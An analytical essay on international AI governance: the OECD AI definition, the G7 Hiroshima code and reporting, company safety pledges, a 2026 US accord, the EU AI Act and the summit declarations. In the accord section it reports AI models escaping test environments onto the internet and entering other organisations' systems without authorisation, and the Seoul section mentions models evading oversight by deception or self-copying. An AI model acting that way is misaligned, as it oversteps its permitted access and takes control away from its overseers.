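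Villalobos and Maas draw on the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a new technology to control it well, and by the time they understand it, it is hard to change. A detailed treaty agreed in a hurry could fix poor rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are difficult to amend. Postponing the detail leaves room for better rules later. They favour a hybrid, with specific duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste worked this way, regulating the movement of waste in detail and leaving liability for damage to a later protocol.

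Such protocols have followed their framework conventions at very different speeds. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. For two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the gaps were ten and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after the ozone convention. To explain the long gaps, Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments often settle for a framework because they are deadlocked, and are still deadlocked when they turn to the protocol. In the meantime, a government may treat the framework's vague minimum as all it has to do. Villalobos and Maas also doubt whether the world has time to begin with unspecific duties when the risks from AI may be more immediate than those of climate change.

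These drawbacks are serious, but they apply at least as much to a recommendation, which is just as vague and binds no one while the detail is missing. The reply therefore defeats the claim that uncertainty rules out a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention is further evidence. According to Karamanli, it is essentially technology-neutral so that it will last, and the OECD gives almost the same reason for the flexible wording of its Recommendation. The Council of Europe's negotiators faced the same uncertainty as the OECD's and also wrote in general terms, but they produced a treaty.

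Uncertainty therefore explains why the Principles are imprecise much better than it explains why they are non-binding. A non-binding text is still easier to update in smaller matters. If another technical change makes the definition of an AI system obsolete, the OECD could probably replace it within months, whereas the parties to the convention would have to amend a treaty.

### The definition's passage into binding law

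The evidence is strongest for shared vocabulary, because a borrowed definition is easier to trace than a borrowed value. In April 2024 the OECD reported that both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention had adopted its revised definition. The Act dates from June 2024 and the convention opened for signature that September, so the same definition was in a binding regulation and a treaty within ten months of the revision.

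The wording supports this claim, though the OECD has an interest in making it. Both later texts describe a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs from the input it receives, for explicit or implicit objectives. The differences are small. For example, the Act includes autonomy in the main definition, while the OECD mentions it in a separate sentence. The OECD's website also lists the United States and the United Nations among those using its definition and its description of the AI system lifecycle.

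Other international processes also influenced the OECD, which says it replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match their language. It describes 2023 as a "window of opportunity" for changing the definition, probably because negotiators in Brussels and Strasbourg were settling their own definitions at about the same time. This looks more like several groups of officials converging on one text than governments obeying the OECD.

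The shared vocabulary did not require enforcement. A government that invents its own definition of AI makes trade and cooperation harder for its own companies and regulators, and gains little. Departures are also easy to see because definitions appear in published laws. Guzman and Meyer expect agreements to be self-enforcing under these conditions, as with the shared procedure for inspecting ships.

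Governments agree less than the common wording suggests. A definition decides which products a law covers, so a government might want to read it narrowly to spare its own industry. Two regulators could use the same sentence and disagree about whether a piece of older statistical software "infers" anything. The OECD issued an explanatory memorandum in December 2023 to accompany the new definition, but it cannot settle such a disagreement. Governments put the definition into law without being forced to, but a non-binding text does little to ensure that regulators apply it the same way.

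The same definition now appears in a treaty, apparently without trouble, so its success does not show why governments chose a non-binding text for it. A non-binding text was more convenient because the OECD could finish it in a year and skip ratification. The most plausible account of the Principles is that governments wanted a common vocabulary and left it non-binding because that was faster and they lost almost nothing by it.

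### From general principles to limits on frontier AI

That account depends on governments having little to gain by departing from the shared definition, since doing so mostly harms the government that departs. If governments instead agreed to stop their companies from training models above a certain level of capability, one that quietly allowed a company to continue might gain a commercial or military lead over those that kept the agreement. Much of the harm would then fall on other countries. Such a breach would also be easier to hide, because a training run, unlike a statute, need not be public.

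The Principles barely address such choices. In the closest provision, added in 2024, adherents agreed only that mechanisms should be in place "as appropriate" to override or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. They did not specify which systems need these mechanisms, how much harm is undue, or who would check, so a government can endorse the provision without asking any developer to change what it does.

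Villalobos and Maas are more hopeful about moving from shared principles to firm rules. They point to UN resolutions in which states have called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and to a growing view that some types or uses of AI should be prohibited. They argue that a framework convention could build on this common ground to set specific duties at once, perhaps including a ban on highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. The OECD's experience gives some reason to doubt that the common ground extends that far. Its adherents could agree within a year that AI should be robust, secure and safe because each remained free to decide what those words required. A ban would take that freedom away, and the few countries whose companies could build the banned systems would lose the most.

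## Codes and pledges for companies: the G7 Hiroshima code and after

A handful of companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI, including what to train, how to test it and when to release it. One explanation for the use of non-binding texts is that they are aimed at these companies, which cannot join a treaty but can adopt a code or make a pledge and apply it to all their operations without waiting for each country to legislate.

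The argument is most persuasive for governments with no frontier developer at home. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, they have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. A minister in Seoul or Ottawa cannot order a laboratory in California to test a model before release, but can invite its chief executive to a summit and ask for a promise. How well this justifies avoiding treaties depends on whether codes and pledges influence the companies, and on whether governments have any binding way to influence them.

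### The Hiroshima code

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading rapidly. They asked a group of officials to cooperate with the OECD and hold their discussions by the end of the year. *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of how AI governance treats gender, lists the four parts of the process: an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems, and joint projects. The leaders issued the code of conduct on 30 October 2023.

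The code contains eleven actions for developers:

- identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release
- look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release, and deal with them
- publish each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses
- share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers
- adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management
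- invest in security, including protection against insiders
- help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible
- give priority to research on safety and on risks to society
- give priority to uses that address problems such as climate change and disease
- support international technical standards
- protect personal data and intellectual property in the data that systems use.

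*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) quotes the code's request for "evaluation reports" and for information on dangerous capabilities. But the code sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. A company that finds a dangerous capability can carry out all eleven actions and still release the model if it judges it has taken appropriate measures.

The Hiroshima code was also less direct than the argument about companies implies, because governments negotiated and adopted it. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* notes that the companies behind the Seoul pledge of May 2024 had not explicitly endorsed or signed the code. For more than a year, the code recorded what seven governments and the EU wanted developers to do, but developers had no formal way to accept it.

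### The OECD reporting framework

The G7 dealt with that gap by setting up a system of public reports. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) traces the idea to the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, after which the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring the code's voluntary application. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched the final version on 7 February 2025. Leading AI developers contributed to the design, according to Business at OECD (2025), which represents business at the OECD. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* names ten firms that pledged early to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

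The questions follow the code's eleven actions, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains. A company answers them, attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and repeats this each year. The OECD publishes the answers in full and, according to a disclaimer on its website, does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. Taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework.

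Participation has been modest. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports in April 2025. Its later analysis covered 20, and it now gives the first-round total as 25. The *Hiroshima AI Process* page of CAIDP, an American digital-policy centre, has the same figure for 4 May 2026, so only about five organisations joined after the analysis. The participants are a mixed group. A table in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a ten-page report from Abeja, a medium-sized Japanese company, alongside 18 pages from Hitachi and 23 from Amazon.

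The reports do contain useful information. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first 20. Developers of highly capable models describe capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Larger technology firms concentrate on risks to society as a whole and have more advanced evaluation methods. Most organisations tell users when they are dealing with AI, but few have gone beyond trials of watermarks and similar tools. Several participants found that the exercise improved communication between their own engineers, lawyers and executives. Some reported to signal support for international norms, and others to prepare for regulation or reassure clients.

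It is much harder to tell from the reports whether a company follows the code. Bogen and colleagues' review for Brookings found that the flexible format attracted a wide range of participants but made their submissions hard to compare, and it recommended stronger verification. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, points to a more basic gap. A company could describe its risk management process without naming any risk it faces or any measure against one.

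Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. They have a point, since a firm that admits a weakness would look worse than one that wrote vaguely. But if outsiders cannot check or compare the reports, a company that ignores the code risks little harm to its reputation.

The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May 2026, with a more structured form and separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. *Unmitigated?* considers it an improvement. The new version also moves the system further from frontier AI. The OECD (2026) stressed in its press release the extension "beyond large model developers", and small firms were a particular target. The 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version include a preparatory school, the Paris public transport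 operator and the online clothing retailer Zalando. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral are on the list, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are not. Companies that have not pledged may still report, and both Anthropic and Google reported in the first round.

### Promises at the White House and in Seoul

Company pledges come closer to what the explanation describes, because the companies themselves make the promise.

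| Date | Pledge | Companies | Who arranged it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven, later sixteen | US government | Outside testing of models, but no monitoring of the pledge |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen at launch | UK and South Korean governments | None required |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Six | US government | An auditor that each company hires |
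| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Several, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Ditchley Foundation, after an invitation from King Charles III | None known |

The 2023 White House text contained eight commitments. Companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it). They also promised to invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish each model's capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best already available. The companies presented the pledge as a temporary substitute for law that would last until regulation on substantially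 the same issues took effect.

The Seoul commitments, which were separate from the Seoul Declaration that governments issued at the same summit, went further. Companies agreed to publish, before the next summit, a safety framework defining the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* points out that nine of the companies had already signed the White House text. Seoul added firms from outside the United States, including China's Zhipu AI. For a British or Korean government, this was an advantage of company pledges, because one text covered American and Chinese developers although neither Washington nor Beijing had accepted any duty. The weakness is that each company writes its own thresholds.

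### Have the companies kept their promises?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published after Seoul. Its 65 criteria were derived from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic, and covered the identification, analysis, treatment and governance of risk. Total scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Common failings included having no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no clear thresholds for pausing development.

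Microsoft's framework earned 75% for a culture of speaking up because it tells employees that they can raise concerns through existing channels, anonymously and with protection from retaliation. It also earned 75% for reporting on its risks because it lists the capabilities that Microsoft tracks and promises to publish information about them. The graders were judging a document, so a well-written policy can score highly even if nobody at the company follows it.

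The grading criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company with a low total score may still have kept its word. It is easier to check whether companies published a framework at all. Sixteen had promised one at launch and the graders examined twelve, so at least four appear to have missed the clearest commitment in the pledge.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covered all sixteen signatories of the earlier pledge. It turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures. For example, the promise to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" became a check on whether a company published the intended uses of its main model. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

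A company that scored zero may still protect its weights well and say little about how, since publishing details could help thieves. Every score based on public evidence combines what a company does with what it discloses, and on security the two can differ widely. The finding is still a problem for anyone relying on the pledge, because outsiders could not tell a secretive company from a negligent one. Neither study shows what the companies would have done without a pledge. Testing a model before selling it makes commercial sense anyway, so the White House pledge may have contributed little to a high score.

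The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment, notes researchers' arguments that the difficulties of voluntary self-governance call for outside audits, verification and common standards.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company withdrawing a demanding promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company reasoned that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk.

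Critics thought Anthropic was giving up its restraint just as restraint was becoming expensive. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories objected to Anthropic warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited the February decision.

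Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them, it can change its policy without openly breaking the pledge.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible for a single company in a competitive market, which weakens the case for relying on pledges. A company can easily keep a promise to publish a document whatever its competitors do, but it may lose its competitive position if it keeps a promise to stop training. If even a developer that wanted to make such a promise will not keep it alone, the remedy is a rule that also covers its competitors, which companies cannot impose on one another.

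### The "morally binding" accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House also calls it an Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's official name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the text to incidents at three of the companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments.

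Each company is to establish four layers of control. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far its behaviour matches its developer's intentions) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
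2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The third layer improves on the Hiroshima reports, which nobody verifies. But the company chooses the auditor, and under the fourth layer the auditor reports to the company's own board. The accord also sets no standard for the auditor to apply. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard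 for self-regulation, but says it leaves important questions unanswered.

The signatories disagreed about what they had begun. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump described the accord as morally binding, but that phrase has no legal effect, and Mascellino confirms that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

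The government has since backed the accord with some pressure. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It began a 120-day term in mid-October, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The commission's involvement could matter because American law allows it to act against companies that deceive consumers. A firm that falsely claimed in public to have an auditor might face a deception case, even though no court would enforce the accord itself.

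Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines that the companies and the task force agreed in early December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. Stan calls the deadlines voluntary, which is a better description than "binding", the term LaCasse uses in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

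The same article by LaCasse covers an even newer pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. These are ten general statements, for example that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans should stay in control. They took about two months to negotiate. Companies can evidently agree to such a text very quickly, probably because its statements are so general.

### Treaties that control private companies

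Governments regularly use treaties to control what private companies do, so the explanation fails its first test. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each party to apply the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies on its territory, and to open certain commercial chemical plants to international inspectors. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that private companies made and sold.

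The nearest precedent comes from the OECD. The United States made it a crime in 1977 for its companies to bribe foreign officials, and American businesses complained for years that competitors abroad had no such restriction. The United States pressed its allies to adopt the same rule, and they accepted a non-binding OECD recommendation in 1994 and a treaty in 1997. The parties to the treaty must outlaw such bribery and hold companies liable for it, and they review one another's laws and prosecutions. A government that has restricted its own companies therefore has a good reason to want a treaty that places the same restriction on their foreign rivals.

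The small number of frontier developers ought to make a treaty easier. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, companies in the United States and China build most of the most capable models, so two governments could bring nearly all of them under a common rule. One of the two, the United States, belongs to the G7. In October 2023 the G7 states could have promised one another to make the eleven Hiroshima actions compulsory at home. Several of them were then negotiating the Council of Europe's convention, which also deals with private companies, so they knew how to write such a promise.

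The legal forms of these texts also do not fit the explanation that the main obstacle to binding rules is that companies cannot join treaties. Of the thirteen main intergovernmental texts since 2019, four address companies, either alone or alongside governments, and all four are non-binding. Eight of the other nine, which address only governments or UN bodies, are also non-binding. The numbers are small, but if the explanation were right, governments should have been much more willing to make binding commitments about their own conduct.

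A treaty can set duties and leave the detail to later texts, as framework conventions do, and the EU has separated duty from detail in this way in its domestic law. This is one response to a possible defense of codes, that frontier development is too technical and changes too quickly for a treaty to regulate in detail.

### Binding the same companies at home

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. It allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which the European Commission was to be able to impose from August 2026.

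The Commission set out the detail in a code of practice published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a voluntary framework that supports compliance with the Act. A company that signs can use the code to show it is meeting its legal duties. One that refuses, as Meta did, has the same duties and must show compliance another way. The Hiroshima code covers much of the same ground, but it isn't backed by legal duties.

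Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, found that companies reporting on the G7's Hiroshima code emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This hints that the legislation influences them more than the code does, though they may have been trying to please regulators. But the finding fits the studies of pledges, in which companies did least where a promise was hard for outsiders to check.

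*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reviews both sides of the dispute over how far EU law changes conduct elsewhere. One argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation, because the paperwork is cheap compared with building the model. The other is that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself. Maintaining a separate version for each market would be expensive, so a company that signed would probably follow the code worldwide. The second argument is stronger for frontier safety, where rules are meant to change the model or the way a company tests it.

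There is little binding law outside the EU. The same survey found only 22% of the relevant provisions in binding law, and only the EU required model developers to carry out evaluations. For most other governments, a pledge may be the only direct way to influence developers. The explanation fits those governments best, but it does not fit governments that have power over the developers.

Voluntary texts may also become a basis for law. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, Marco Pasqua traces parts of the AI Act to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, and describes soft law as a "living laboratory" for rules that legislators can adopt later. Several of the Hiroshima actions, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, are also duties under the Act. Pasqua's account of how codes and pledges help legislators is reasonable, but apart from the Council of Europe's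 convention, the law that followed was again domestic.

The United States government has publicly preferred self-regulation but has also used compulsion. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

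Washington acted against Anthropic without a new statute or treaty, and bills to regulate frontier AI were still before Congress in December. The action was more coercive than anything in the Hiroshima code or the September accord. It was also entirely discretionary. The government could impose the restriction, lift it less than three weeks later and treat the next company differently, without explaining itself to any other state. A treaty covering the same models would have limited that discretion. The American government can control these companies when it wants to, so its reluctance to make binding promises to other governments must have another cause.

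## Wide participation: the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and later summits

A government that wants common rules for American and Chinese developers needs an agreement that both the United States and China will join. The usual argument for a non-binding text is that it can attract states that would refuse a treaty. But the text can include only what the most reluctant government accepts, so it has less substance.

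Seven of the non-binding texts on AI that governments issued between November 2023 and November 2026 help test this explanation. Most came from a series of summits. Since all seven are non-binding, comparing them shows how content affects participation. They are weaker evidence of how legal form affects it, because nobody offered the same states a treaty.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the EU as "represented" and has no signature block, although most accounts say they signed it. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, and Britain recorded this by adding a line to the declaration's web page.

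The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They resolved to meet again in 2024 and, without setting deadlines, to identify risks of shared concern, build a scientific understanding of them, develop their own policies in response and support a research network.

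The drafters also left much to national discretion. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total, and "national circumstances" occurs twice. Even on frontier risks, governments promised to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They set no threshold of danger, required no tests, created no body to follow up and did not mention military uses. They affirmed that developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not ask them to submit a model to anyone. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, overstates this when it reports that the Declaration calls on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

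A commentary in the Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the Bletchley declaration as "commonplace platitudes". That fairly describes its promises but is less fair to its account of the risks, because the United States and China had not previously endorsed a joint warning about catastrophic harm from frontier models.

Little about the drafting is public. The governments released the Declaration on the first day, so officials must have settled the wording before the delegates met. Sunak had announced the summit in June, which left them less than five months to draft it. No published draft shows that the drafters removed binding language to keep a particular country from withdrawing.

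### Why China joined

Sunak faced criticism at home for inviting China, including from former prime minister Liz Truss. He replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers, according to *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023). The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, still suggested that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" certain sessions among like-minded countries (Fortune, 2023). Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, nevertheless attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes that nobody publicly acknowledged his attendance at the time.

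Outsiders can only infer Beijing's reasons for joining. The Declaration required very little of China, which did not have to restrict a company or admit a foreign inspector. By joining, China gained recognition as a leading AI power, two weeks after the United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Wu told the summit that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Bill Drexel, an analyst whom Henshall interviewed, took as an allusion to those controls. Wu also defended the open release of models, which benefits China. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes Wu's appeals for broad participation and a voice for developing countries. The Declaration includes favorable language on both.

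Concern about the technology may also have contributed. A week before the summit, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-written a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel thought official approval of the paper might indicate real worry in Beijing, or that safety talks might buy China time to develop its own systems. Status and how little signing required are easier to support as explanations than either of these motives, since they fit both Wu's speech and the text.

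China might have accepted a treaty with the same wording. According to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), Wu said Beijing was ready to help build an international governance framework. A binding promise to study risks and meet again would have constrained China only slightly more than a non-binding one.

### Seoul, May 2024

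South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It had separate sessions for leaders and ministers, and according to CSIS the hosts invited China only to the ministers' session.

The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration on behalf of the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it with the summit's other two texts. The leaders backed the G7's Hiroshima code and took note of the safety commitments that companies made at the same summit. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they stated their ambition to build an international network for AI safety science, whose members might share information about models, monitor incidents and create tests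 together.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. They went further than the Bletchley declaration by describing the capabilities that would worry them most. A model might help non-state actors to acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the following summit, in France. The risk-management frameworks they envisaged covered models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes any model that a military or a developer keeps for its own use.

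China attended the ministers' session but did not join the Ministerial Statement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. The leaders had adopted the Seoul Declaration in a session to which China was not invited, so China did not turn down that text, although *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, says China refrained from signing it.

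China may have objected to the content, which had moved from studying risks towards defining limits. It may equally have objected to its treatment, since the ministers were building on priorities that the leaders had discussed without it. No public evidence settles which. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 25 supported the more specific text, but China, one of the three that did not, was home to many of the world's leading developers.

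Governments missed their target for shared thresholds, and more than two years after Seoul they had still not agreed on any. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described agreement on thresholds as a key next step for the summits. The ministers had stated the target only as an ambition, and missing it carried no penalty.

### Two refusals in Paris

France broadened the agenda of its February 2025 AI Action Summit beyond safety to include public goods, the labour market, culture and global governance. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that the summit "pivoted to boosterism" and exposed deep fractures instead of building on Bletchley. About 60 states and organisations, including China, endorsed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

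Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the refusals to the statement's language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. This is plausible for the United States. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and immediately revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI safety. Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said that AI should stay free of ideological bias. The US government gave no detailed objection to the text.

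Natorski's explanation fits Britain less well. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but refused to sign because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain joined separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it is unlikely to have objected to the word "sustainable". Some critics suspected that it wanted to stay close to Washington, which the government denied.

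*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that Anne Bouverot, the French head of the Paris summit, had called for a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. The Paris statement created no such body. This is the closest the summits come to a case of governments giving up a binding proposal, but nobody has shown that France dropped the idea to keep a particular state's support, and the United States did not sign the statement anyway.

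### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the largest summit so far. Delegates came from more than 100 countries, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, and the organisers wanted to turn the discussion from risk towards practical benefits. The declaration has seven themes, according to the Free Press Journal, including science, skills, energy-efficient systems and wider access to AI resources. One theme, "secure & trusted AI", covers safety along with other concerns.

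Counts of the signatories vary by date and source. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations. The Free Press Journal's headline figure of 88 countries probably includes the two organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU. Both the United States and China joined.

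Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi declaration, only voluntary initiatives such as one to pool research capabilities. The United States endorsed it, although Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, had made clear in a speech at the summit that the country had little appetite for global governance of AI (Fortune, 2026). Brookings (2026) inferred that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. A government with that position would almost certainly have refused a treaty, so New Delhi is the best example of a state endorsing a non-binding text when it would have rejected a binding one.

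### Two texts in the autumn of 2026

Later that year, some governments tried for more demanding language. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Norway and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, summarises their three requests:

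- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, with outside experts having enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region to obtain trusted evaluations.
- UN members should consider creating an international organisation that would write standards, check compliance and call governments together once AI passes certain levels of capability.

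The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just announced that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's upcoming G20 presidency.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine government signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

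These signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to set up ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories were more cautious about serious incidents, recognising only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

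The shutdown provision is much more concrete than anything agreed at Bletchley, but it does not require anyone to use the mechanism at any particular level of danger. The French safety group CeSIA argued that the declaration had no means of enforcement, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also points to the absence of shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

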